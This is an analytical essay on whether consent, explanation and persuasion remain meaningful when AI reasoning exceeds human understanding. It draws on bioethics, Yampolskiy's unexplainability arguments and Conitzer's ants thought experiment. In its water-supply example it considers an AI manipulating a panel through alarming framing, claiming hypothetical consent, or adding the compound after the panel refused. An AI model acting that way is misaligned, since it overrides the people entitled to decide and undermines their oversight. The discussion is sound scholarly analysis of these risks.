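# Limits of explanation and consent when AI capability far exceeds human understanding

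## What consent, explanation and persuasion require

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems give advice in medicine, science and public administration, and in some fields they reach answers that the people relying on them could not have reached alone. When one party knows far more than another, the usual safeguards are explanation and consent. The expert gives reasons, and the person affected decides. Both safeguards depend on that person understanding the reasons. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask how far these safeguards still work when no one can follow or check a system's reasons.

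Doctors have long faced a milder form of this problem. A Hippocratic text of the fifth century BC told them to conceal most things from the patient, and one of Plato's characters mocks the doctor who stops to explain, because the sick man "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which quotes both, describes how this attitude reversed in the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential in research, and informed consent came to dominate clinical practice as well. A patient who knows no medicine can now veto what a roomful of specialists recommend, which seems odd at first.

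### The elements of informed consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and authorisation. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) gives this list and a longer one that adds the expert's recommendation and separates the patient's decision from the authorisation.

Disclosure means telling the person what is material to the choice. Beauchamp and Faden limit the duty to the risks and benefits that a reasonable patient needs to decide among the alternatives. Other legal standards require disclosing what doctors customarily mention, or what this particular patient, whose values may be unusual, would want to know. *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics that the US health department publishes, lists the procedure, its purposes, its risks and expected benefits, the alternatives, and the chance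 to ask questions and withdraw. It does not list how the expert arrived at the proposal. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this omission with a doctor who explains prostate surgery and its risks at length. The doctor does not mention that a machine-learning system picked surgery over watchful monitoring, so the patient does not know where the advice came from.

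Consent also requires understanding, because people can hear a disclosure and miss its point. Many participants in drug trials do not understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not benefit them. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich describe what they call the standard view, that information must be disclosed because people must understand it for their consent to be valid. *The Belmont Report* makes investigators responsible for checking whether subjects have understood, and this responsibility grows with the risk.

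Voluntariness requires that nobody else control the choice, for instance by threats. Competence is the capacity to understand and decide. Young children and unconscious patients lack it, so someone else decides for them. Authorisation means giving permission, and going along with a doctor is not enough. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent of American physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Most seemed to think it meant disclosure.

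The term "informed consent" has two senses. In the first, it is a person's own autonomous authorisation, given with substantial understanding and without control by others. In the second, it is whatever approval satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may consent in the first sense even though the rules treat her consent as void, while an adult who signs a form without reading it consents only in the second. The difference matters for AI because an institution could easily write rules that count a click as consent to advice nobody understood.

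How much of this an act requires depends on the stakes. A nurse doesn't need to explain needles at length before drawing blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that more is required when an intervention is riskier, affects a person's life more, or depends more on contested values, and when the practitioner has less supervision.

A person's refusal can bind others even when the person knew too little to give valid consent. Beauchamp and Faden call a refusal "informed" when it meets the same conditions as an informed consent, but doctors also honour refusals that don't meet them. If a competent adult turns down a safe and useful operation because of a plain factual mistake, and there is no time to correct him, doctors still may not operate on him.

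### Explaining a conclusion and verifying it

Explaining a conclusion means giving someone a grasp of why it holds, while verifying it means establishing that it is true. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A schoolchild who is told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can verify it in a minute without any idea of how to find the factors. People can also understand an explanation without having verified it. Doctors long explained stomach ulcers by stress and excess acid, which any patient could follow, but a bacterium turned out to cause a large share of them.

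Machine-checked proof is the clearest case of verification without understanding. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Once the kernel accepts the proof, a person can rely on the theorem even if the proof is a million lines long and nobody can explain why it works. People still have to trust the kernel. They also have to check that the formal statement means what they wanted to know, because the kernel will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

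*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) ties explanation more closely to verification, describing the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program explains the sacrifice of its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve. That works because the rules of chess settle what counts as correct. A forecast about next year's illnesses has no such rules, so people check it by testing its parts, looking at the forecaster's past record, or waiting. *Verification* therefore covers methods of very different strength, and a claim that someone "can check" an AI system's advice means little until it is clear how.

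People who rely on AI advice have to answer for their own decisions. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) holds that explanation should enable them to justify, to a reasonable extent, the decisions they based on that advice. This is a more modest goal than full transparency, which humans seldom achieve about themselves.

### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Before modern AI, philosophers of science had already encountered reasoning that people could not follow in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge. *Deep opacity and AI* reports that Durán and Formanek tied the idea to justification, so that a process is opaque if the person cannot access and survey all the steps that justify the result. Under both definitions, opacity depends on the person and can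 change over time. A climate model may be opaque to a minister and much less so to its programmers, and a better instrument may later make clear what is opaque this year.

An AI system may be opaque for several reasons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes a company's refusal to give access to its model from cases where the computation has more relevant steps than a human can follow. Cohen takes a similar distinction from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, between developers who will not share how an algorithm works and developers who cannot. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even a competent engineer with full access may be unable to understand a system, because the network has too many connections or because retraining replaces each version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

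Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, *essential* opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone when that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies this definition to neural networks. Reasoning that is essentially opaque to every human is incomprehensible, meaning that no human could follow it even with full access to it. From here on, "opacity" refers to the weaker condition, in which people lack the tools or the access. A subpoena or better tools for inspecting neural networks may remove opacity, but they would not make incomprehensible reasoning understandable. Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of advanced AI must be incomprehensible.

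People can have full access to a system's computation without understanding it. Yampolskiy notes that one could, in principle, rewrite any neural network as an enormous decision tree made only of "if" statements. Anyone could read any line of it, but no one would understand the whole, so it is hard to classify the computation as either comprehensible or incomprehensible to humans. If someone fails to follow a system's reasoning, that is also weak evidence that no human could, because the person may lack a good textbook rather than a concept that no human can have.

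### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice by offering reasons or evidence. For example, a doctor persuades a patient to take a drug when she shows him the evidence that it works, he weighs it, and he takes the drug because he is convinced.

Now suppose he is not convinced, and the doctor makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He is intimidated, wants to stay on good terms with her, and gives in. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used this case in 1986 as an example of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells it. The doctor has changed his choice by exploiting his wish to please, without giving him any better reason to think the drug is good for him.

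Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The standard example is a robber who says "Your money or your life". The robber does not impair his victim's judgement, but he makes every option except one unbearable. Coercion can also remove the victim's choice altogether, as when someone drags a patient into a treatment room. Consent to a medical procedure is invalid if the patient gives it under a threat like the robber's.

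Manipulation, the middle category, is hard to define. Some philosophers treat it as influence that bypasses reason, or at least escapes notice. That fits subliminal advertising but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone. Others treat it as trickery, in which the manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, but this also leaves out nagging, as well as peer pressure. A third group treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers the doctor's displeasure but not the con artist. None of these accounts is generally accepted. This report uses a working definition that is deliberately broad enough to cover the clear cases from each, namely changing a belief or choice by bypassing *or exploiting* a person's judgement.

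True statements can still be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording is manipulating the patient. Choosing which accurate facts to present can raise the same worry, and a system that knows vastly more than its audience has a great many to choose from.

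### What counts as a large capability gap

A capability gap is the difference between what a system can work out and what the people relying on it can work out or check. The gap is large when those people can neither reach the system's conclusion themselves nor check it by any means they have. The ability to check matters most. Someone who could never have found the factors of 8,051 is in no danger from a system that finds them, because they can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer.

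Human institutions already operate with gaps in expertise. Legislatures delegate interest rates to central bankers who know more economics than they do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works because the gap is bounded, so the legislature can still monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost calls the underlying condition cognitive comparability, a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. When the asymmetry is radical, the relation may reverse, with the agent understanding its supervisors far better than they understand it.

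The word "superhuman" can describe three different kinds of lead over people. A system with a *narrow lead* is ahead in one field, as a chess engine is, and its users can still judge it by its results and by what they know from outside the field. A system with a *broad lead* is ahead in most fields, including the ones people would use to check its work in the others, so outside knowledge helps much less. A system with a *conceptual lead* reasons with concepts humans cannot form, much as a dog can learn that a trip to the vet ends in a needle but cannot learn what a vaccine is.

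These don't have to arrive in order. A narrow system might have a conceptual lead in its own field, and Humphreys allows that neural networks' internal representations may pick out aspects of reality that humans are perhaps unable to interpret.

As of October 2026, the leading systems have a narrow lead in several areas, most visibly in mathematics, where OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that month by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs. A broad lead is less clear. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. A conceptual lead remains a conjecture.

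### The water-supply example

Suppose that an AI system advises a public health panel to add a compound to a city's water. It predicts that a disease will otherwise spread there within a few years, and that the compound will prevent it. The panel's members understand the claim. They know what the compound is, what dose the system recommends, which disease it predicts and roughly how many people it predicts will fall ill. But they cannot check the reasoning that leads from the data to the forecast, or from the forecast to the compound. After discussing the recommendation, they reject it.

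Most of the elements of informed consent are in place. The panel is competent, nobody has threatened it, and it has received all the information that *The Belmont Report* lists. It understands the proposal but not the grounds for it. Verification is harder than in mathematics, where a small trusted program called a kernel can check a formal proof, because nothing equivalent exists for epidemics. The only test the whole panel would accept is to wait and see whether the disease appears, but waiting gives up the chance to prevent it.

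The example involves a panel because everyone receives the water. Public health measures usually need little individual consent, just as a new traffic rule doesn't need each driver's approval. Where a risk is too technical for most individuals to assess, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent suggests relying on other protections, including democratic decisions about the remaining risk. The panel is one such protection. If it cannot judge the proposal either, the residents have no better-informed body to rely on.

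The system could respond to the refusal with more evidence, which would be persuasion. It could instead present the same forecast in whatever wording most alarms the members, which would at least come close to manipulation. It could also claim hypothetical consent, meaning that the panel would have agreed if it had been able to follow the argument. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious stranger, but the panel, unlike the stranger, has refused. Finally, if the system controls the pumps, it could add the compound anyway. That would be an override, which means acting against the actual refusal of a person or public body.

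## Arguments on whether consent is valid without understanding

If the panel in the water-supply example instead voted to approve the compound, its members would still be unable to check the forecast of the disease or the claim that the compound would prevent it. Writers on consent disagree about how much the members would have to understand for their approval to be valid consent. Some hold that consent is invalid if the person giving it doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. Others think it is enough to understand the stakes, or that trustworthy institutions can make up for what a person doesn't understand. Still others appeal to the consent people would give if they were better informed.

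### Consent as autonomous authorisation

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp describe informed consent as autonomous authorisation, an account that later writers mostly either defend or attack. They point out in the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that this kind of consent doesn't require disclosure. A doctor who already knows all about the operation she needs can give informed consent without being told anything.

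A patient who authorises a treatment, rather than going along with it, takes on some responsibility for what follows and gives the doctor the right to go ahead. Faden and Beauchamp require her to understand both that she is doing this and what she is authorising.

This account is more compatible with AI advice than it seems. Faden and Beauchamp say that where or how a proposal originated makes no difference, and they accept that a patient could autonomously authorise her doctor to make all her treatment decisions. By the same reasoning, the panel could knowingly authorise a gamble on an unchecked forecast. Its consent would fail if the members thought someone had confirmed the forecast, because they would be mistaken about what they were authorising.

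Some writers set a stricter standard for consent. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that patients must understand what is being done to them "including by what means". On this view, an AI system's analysis of a patient's data is a medical act, so the patient has a right to know about it, to refuse it or to ask for human review. The panel knows about the system and can refuse. But if "means" includes the system's reasoning, nobody could consent to a proposal that rests on incomprehensible reasoning.

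*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) adds that, from the perspective of the person consenting, consent is valid only if her relevant beliefs are true. The panel cannot tell whether it meets this condition. If the disease was never going to arrive, the panel's approval was invalid from the start, even though nobody lied to it. The paper also has a practical test, under which the party receiving consent must not mislead or subjugate the person giving it. An honest but mistaken system would pass this test, so the same vote could be valid by one standard and invalid by the other.

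In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, Steinberg (2024) argues from *radical ignorance* that some AI systems make informed consent impossible for everyone. An AI system may change how it operates over time, so someone who agrees to use it also agrees to what it will become, which nobody can know at the moment of consent. Better explanations would not help, because they can only describe the system as it is today.

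Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, make a similar argument about people whose data AI developers use for training. A voice actor may let a company use her recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could also produce hate speech or a political endorsement in her voice. Later training can take the model even further from what she agreed to. She also can't easily withdraw, because the company may have to retrain the model from scratch to remove the influence of her recordings.

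In the water-supply example, the force of this argument depends on what the panel approves. The argument applies in full if the panel lets the system choose what goes into the water for the next ten years, learning as it goes. But if the panel approves one compound at one dose for one year, radical ignorance hardly arises, because the compound won't change. The argument is therefore a good reason to give narrow and short-lived permissions, but it doesn't show that the panel can never consent to anything a self-changing system recommends.

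The argument may also rule out too much, since people often consent to things whose outcomes they cannot know in advance. Some medical treatments change a patient's values or personality, so she can't know beforehand what her life afterwards will be like. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, discuss Daniel Villiger's argument that consent to such treatments can still be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent describes related replies, according to which a patient who understands poorly can still give valid consent if she knows this and either suspends judgement or wants the treatment anyway. The panel could meet that condition, because its members know that they cannot check the forecast.

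### Understanding the stakes

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it reduces pain, yet few people would deny that patients could consent to taking it. Those patients knew roughly what the pill was for and what might go wrong. If that was enough, someone might consent to an AI system's recommendation by understanding its effects on her and her alternatives. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* defends a version of this view, arguing that a black-box system need not deprive patients of the information that informed consent requires.

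Manson and O'Neill explain why knowing the stakes might be enough for valid consent. *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* treats consent as a way of waiving particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. A review of the book, titled *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), gives the example of surgery. People have an obligation not to cut each other, and a patient who consents to an operation waives that obligation for that surgeon and that operation. What she needs to know depends on what she is waiving, so open-heart surgery calls for a different standard of consent from taking a pulse.

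Manson and O'Neill argue that patients interpret and doubt what doctors tell them and draw their own conclusions, so informing a patient is not simply a transfer of information. Patients also often cannot work out the benefits and drawbacks for themselves. If the law required them to understand everything relevant, they might need a medical degree before they could consent to anything. Manson and O'Neill conclude that medicine has to rely on "intelligently placed trust", which requires a workable system of accountability.

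On this account, the panel would be waiving the residents' claim against having new substances put in their water. To waive it knowingly, the panel needs to know what the substance is, how much of it people will drink and what harm it might do. It doesn't need to understand the forecast, but the forecast is the only reason to waive the claim. Manson and O'Neill want consent procedures to consider the reasons for a waiver as well as the obligations it sets aside. The panel would have to trust the system about those reasons, so it would need some evidence that the trust was intelligently placed.

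Another defence of the same answer appeals to the interests of the person consenting. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer object that the autonomous-authorisation account stops people with less than substantial understanding from joining research, even when they would probably prefer to join. In their view, it also neglects how risks and benefits should shape the standard for valid consent. A strict rule would likewise stop the panel's members from consenting, even if they wanted the protection and were willing to accept the uncertainty.

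In a 2020 analysis of US case law on informed consent, Cohen concluded that a doctor would generally not be liable for failing to tell a patient that an AI system helped to form a recommendation. Doctors already draw on journal articles and things they learned in medical school without listing them for the patient, and an AI system could be one more input. Doctors also recommend aspirin without explaining that they don't know how it works.

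Cohen considers the objection that an opaque AI system might be closer to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, than to a journal article. Any reasonable patient would want to know if a doctor chose a drug by consulting the toy, and the doctor cannot explain the AI system's answers either. Cohen replies that the doctor has no reason to think the toy works, but may have good reason to think the AI system improves decisions. That reason can be second-hand. For example, most doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely on approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

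Another analogy favours disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case, the patient agreed to one surgeon and another operated. Cohen thinks that an AI system resembles a substitute doctor more closely the more automatically the doctor adopts its recommendations. The case for disclosure is also stronger when the patient asks about AI, when the system is more opaque, and when a hospital uses it to cut costs. Even then, he isn't sure that a court would require disclosure. The panel's system is opaque and the decision rests almost entirely on its recommendation, so by Cohen's criteria people should be told about it. In the example they have been told, so the difficulty is not a lack of disclosure.

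Aspirin's early patients didn't know how it worked, but they and their doctors could see that headaches went away. The FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism nobody understands because trials compare people who took it with people who didn't. A panel considering an AI system's compound for a disease that has not yet appeared has no such evidence of benefit. It could commission ordinary safety tests on healthy people and understand the possible harms reasonably well, but it would have only the system's claim that the compound had any benefit.

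Consent cannot make up for this lack of evidence. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that telling patients about an AI tool does not excuse a health system from showing that the tool is safe and effective. They think it is a mistake to assume that patients can find or correct its defects. Their argument suggests that the city should establish that the system's forecasts are reliable before asking the panel to weigh what remains. If the city uses the panel's approval of the compound as a substitute for that evidence, the vote mainly shifts blame to the panel.

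### Institutions that carry the burden

Steinberg argues that institutions can make consent valid even under radical ignorance. People face the same ignorance outside AI and still seem able to consent. For instance, someone who marries cannot know what her husband will be like in twenty years. If such consent is valid, radical ignorance is not enough by itself to invalidate consent, and something else must explain why it does so in some settings but not in others. Steinberg attributes the difference to institutional conditions that protect people's autonomy. On this view, the practical task is to build those conditions around AI systems.

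In the marriage example, the protective conditions would include laws on divorce and domestic violence, which limit how badly an ill-informed choice can turn out. Participants in medical research have a comparable protection, the right to withdraw at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry connects this right with non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. Prior review by a regulator could also serve as a protective condition, as could Manson and O'Neill's system of accountability. These protections make it safer for a person to go ahead with limited understanding, but they don't increase that understanding.

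*All you Need is Trust?*, a study of views on genomic research in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka, suggests "informed trust" as a possible basis for consent where scientific literacy is low. It does not claim to show that informed trust is sufficient, and it leaves open how researchers can earn trust without exploiting the trust people already have. Exploiting existing trust is also a clear danger with a persuasive AI system.

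Residents cannot easily leave the water supply, so they lack a protection that people have in marriage and medical trials. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* argues that consent to AI in public services means nothing in practice if the government offers no alternative. A resident who doubted the forecast could buy bottled water to drink, but she would still need tap water to wash and cook, so her protection would have to come from the panel.

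It is doubtful that the panel can consent for her. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* argues that democracy cannot be a means of consent, and that voters' ignorance also makes democracies bad at designing protections to replace consent. If this is right, the panel's approval might still give the city legitimate authority to add the compound, but it would replace individual consent rather than make it valid.

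A more serious problem arises when the institutions can't check the system either. In Cohen's example, the patient relies on the doctor, the doctor relies on the FDA, and the FDA relies on a trial. This works because the researchers who ran the trial compared patients who took the drug with patients who did not. If the panel relies on a regulator, and the regulator relies on the same system or on another system that nobody can check, the regulator adds no evidence. Its involvement may even do harm, since residents will reasonably assume that it has evidence of its own.

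Institutions that cannot check the reasoning can still limit the harm if it is wrong. The city could treat one district first, stop after a year unless the panel votes to continue, monitor people's health and set aside money for anyone the compound injures. It could also keep a record of the system's earlier forecasts and check how many came true. These measures work well when mistakes show up early and the city can undo them. They would be much less useful if the compound caused cancer after thirty years, or if controlling the disease required treating the whole city at once.

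The institutional reply works best for the kind of ignorance Steinberg addresses, which is not knowing what the system will become. Institutions can monitor the system as it changes and withdraw permission if they object, but they have to recognise a bad change when it happens. If the capability gap is large enough, they might not, and they would then have the right to withdraw permission without knowing when to use it.

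### What people would agree to if they understood

Doctors who operate on an unconscious stranger often say that they have her "presumed consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that this phrase can mean two things. It could mean that she has presumably consented, which is false, or that she *would* consent if she were able to decide, which is often a reasonable guess because most people want doctors to save their lives. The second meaning, hypothetical consent, has some philosophical standing, since Kant tied respect for persons to treating them in ways they could rationally consent to, whether or not they actually had.

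Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, built a much more ambitious proposal on a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper is about what goal people should give a superintelligent AI system, not when consent is valid. Yudkowsky proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It should then act on those wishes where they agree, which is why he called them "coherent".

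Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two boxes, one containing a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will ask for box A. In a sense he still wants box B, and a helper who knows where the diamond is would not help him by handing over box A. Extrapolation corrects his mistake while keeping his goal. The difficulty grows with what Yudkowsky calls distance. People would readily accept some extrapolated wishes after a short explanation. Others would take years of education to appreciate, and the most distant would be incomprehensible to the people whose wishes they supposedly are.

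The water-supply proposal looks like a short-distance case, because the panel and the system both want fewer people to fall ill and disagree about whether the compound would achieve that. But the panel cannot check the forecast the way someone could check for the diamond by opening the box. If the forecast is right, the panel's members would probably approve the compound once they could follow the argument, and if it is wrong, they would probably reject it. The claim "you would agree if you understood" is therefore no better supported than the forecast, and a panel that cannot check the forecast has no reason to be persuaded by the claim. This does not settle whether the panel's refusal in the original example must be final.

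### Conitzer's ants

Hypothetical consent gets harder to make sense of when people couldn't understand the options even with help. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer points out that nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could never think of. He therefore imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them. Alignment here means doing what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible, and asks whether the ants should be pleased with it.

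In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study the world beyond these tasks, so when a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do. The humans in the second memoir are free to plan ahead, and they want the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the ants, sometimes killing the anteaters too late. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot form the idea of an anteater farm. This differs from most stories about badly specified goals, which usually end with people realising what they should have foreseen.

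In the next three memoirs, the humans work under tighter restrictions, and a fungus destroys the colonies each time. In one, the humans study disease in their spare time and identify the fungus, but they go on doing only the work they did before. In another, they may tell the ants things but not intervene. They can communicate where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. Conitzer compares this arrangement with proposals for AI systems that only answer questions. In the last of the three, the humans may act on what they know as long as the ants would recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand.

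The fungus memoirs are the closest parallel to the water supply case. An adviser that may only inform people is of little use when they cannot understand the information, and a rule that permits only recognisable actions rules out the cure. An important difference is that the ants lack the concepts needed to state the proposal, whereas the panel knows what a disease is and what it means to put something in the water, and is missing only the argument.

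In the sixth memoir, the humans may change anything except the ant hill and the ants' surroundings, which are sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants survive but never live anywhere else, because that would require altering the ant hill. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might, at some level, have liked to live elsewhere, even if their ant hills had to be slightly modified.

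The seventh memoir is about hypothetical consent. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has given up asking them directly and now interprets their behaviour and the few messages they can exchange. After some internal disagreement, the Council has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. An engineer who works on the spaceships may submit his own theory of ant preferences but hasn't had time to read the existing ones.

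Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer. An ant would have to be a very different creature to understand relativity, and it isn't clear why that creature's wishes should count as the ant's. If the Council gave up on preferences and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. The objection about the changed ant also applies to Yudkowsky's most distant cases, where the system would need to change a person so much that her improved self might have little claim to speak for her.

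Conitzer admits that the analogy has limits, since humans have language, mathematics and libraries, and each generation can start from what the last one learned. But he replies that nobody can be confident that humans will eventually understand everything important. He cites quantum physics as a sign of the limit, because people still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century. The example only partly supports him, because physicists disagree about what quantum physics means but can calculate with it and test the results to many decimal places. They can verify it without fully understanding it, whereas an ant can neither verify nor understand it.

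Conitzer concludes that many current ideas about alignment seem inadequate if the AI system is to humans roughly what humans are to ants. He suggests that the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that a really good solution would require settling all the problems of philosophy, though he does not call it hopeless. One such problem is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent system might be better than people at finding them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If there are none, nothing would guide the system towards the right answer when people's instructions did not cover a case.

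He also asks what alignment researchers might have in mind if it isn't this kind of superintelligence, and describes five more modest possibilities:

- AI may surpass humans in every field without going much further, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer sees little reason to expect this.
- AI may be vastly superior in some respects, such as speed, scale or engineering, while remaining worse than humans in others. He finds this more realistic, and thinks that it could still be catastrophic.
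- AI may imitate humans very well with only a shallow understanding, and be dangerous because it is fast or because so many people depend on it.
- AI that is not itself superintelligent may be able to build a system that is. People would then want to prevent it from doing so, or to make sure that it decided responsibly.
- AI may be intellectually far ahead of humans but have no idea what it is like to be one.

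Current alignment methods may work for these systems even if they fail for the ants. The panel's system could be either of the first two kinds. If it is only somewhat ahead of human experts, the panel might understand the forecast after a few years of study and give informed consent in the ordinary sense, provided the disease does not arrive before then. If it is far ahead in epidemiology alone, the members may never understand the forecast, but their knowledge of some parts of the decision is still better than the system's, and they can compare its past predictions with what happened.

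## Theories of explanation and persuasion when the listener cannot check

Even if the panel cannot check the forecast, the system might be able to explain it, or it might persuade the panel to trust it. Several theorists have tried to work out when explanation must fail and how a listener should judge a speaker whose reasons she can't assess. Some of their results are mathematical, but the implications for the panel depend heavily on the assumptions used.

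### Decisions that no explanation could convey

Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He gives the example of a mortgage system that evaluates applicants on a hundred features. If it reports all hundred, along with the weights in its neural network, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important, it leaves out the other 98, which also contributed, and those two alone might have led to the opposite decision.

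Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can restore the original exactly. A useful explanation must likewise be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every file. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one ten-digit string cannot have its own shorter code. Among longer strings of any given length, no method can shorten more than about one in 500 by ten digits or more. He represents each decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a whole number, and concludes that some decisions have no shorter explanation.

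The counting argument is proven, but Yampolskiy assumes that the decisions of advanced AI are among the strings that cannot be compressed. Most strings cannot be compressed because they are random, whereas neural networks work because their data contain patterns, which make data compressible. He also assumes that an explanation must preserve every detail. If a bank refuses an applicant because she has no income, one sentence explains the refusal well enough, even if the other 99 features moved her score slightly.

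*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a similar result without assuming that the model looks like noise. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and shows that any simpler explanation must be wrong on at least one input. An explanation that matched the model on every input would itself be a program that computes the model, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one. But the errors may be rare, or too small to matter to the panel.

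Yampolskiy considers whether a system could limit itself to decisions it can explain. He advises against it because the system would pass over better decisions, which could make it less safe. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) suggests that the loss can sometimes be small. It proves that, for any chosen length, there is a process and a model that predicts it almost as well as possible, where a completely faithful explanation of the model is shorter than the shortest description of the process by that length. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and epidemics may not be one of them. Still, Yampolskiy can't assume that explainable decisions are much worse.

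Yampolskiy's second claim is that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations a system could give. One of his arguments uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. He matches decisions with such statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching may not preserve what the decisions are about. The panel also isn't asking for a proof. Gödel's theorem concerns what a given set of axioms can prove, whoever does the proving, so it doesn't show that a machine would have an explanation that people could not follow.

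In his other argument, Yampolskiy expects the gap in intelligence between superintelligent systems and adults to be similar to or larger than the gap between adults and small children. Adults tell small children that babies come from a seed and an egg, or from a stork, because the children could not follow an account of DNA. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored so high. This step is mostly assumption, because IQ scores rank people against one another and nobody has shown that concepts require a minimum score. He also allows that people might in theory follow such explanations given unlimited time. His claim is therefore best read as one about the limits of human lifespans and memories, which would still cause trouble for a panel that has to decide this year.

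Both of Yampolskiy's definitions require complete accuracy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, instead defines explaining something as giving a particular audience the information that enables them to reach a justified understanding of it. What they need depends on their goals and abilities. Someone who wants to copy a Lego castle, for example, needs to know how the pieces fit together. Feeling that they understand is not enough, because followers of a conspiracy theory feel that too.

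Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that those in power are governing them legitimately and with proper authority. The residents in the water-supply example may therefore need to know who approved the compound, under what rules and on what kind of evidence, more than they need to understand the epidemic model. The panel could tell them all of this, but it would still need its own grounds for believing the forecast.

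### The search for a shared starting point

Even when an explanation exists that the listener could follow, the explainer has to find it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats this as a search problem. It represents each person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find a concept the listener already has and build a path from it to the new one. For example, an engineer explaining to a doctor a medical AI system that combines many decision trees might start from the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions. If she starts with the mathematics instead, the consultation may end before she thinks of that comparison.

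Suppose the explainer knows N_R concepts and the listener shares N_K of them. The concept to be explained isn't shared, which leaves N_R − 1 others to try. Truong and colleagues assume that the explainer tries them one at a time, without repeats. If the first t − 1 attempts fail, the next succeeds with probability N_K/(N_R − t).

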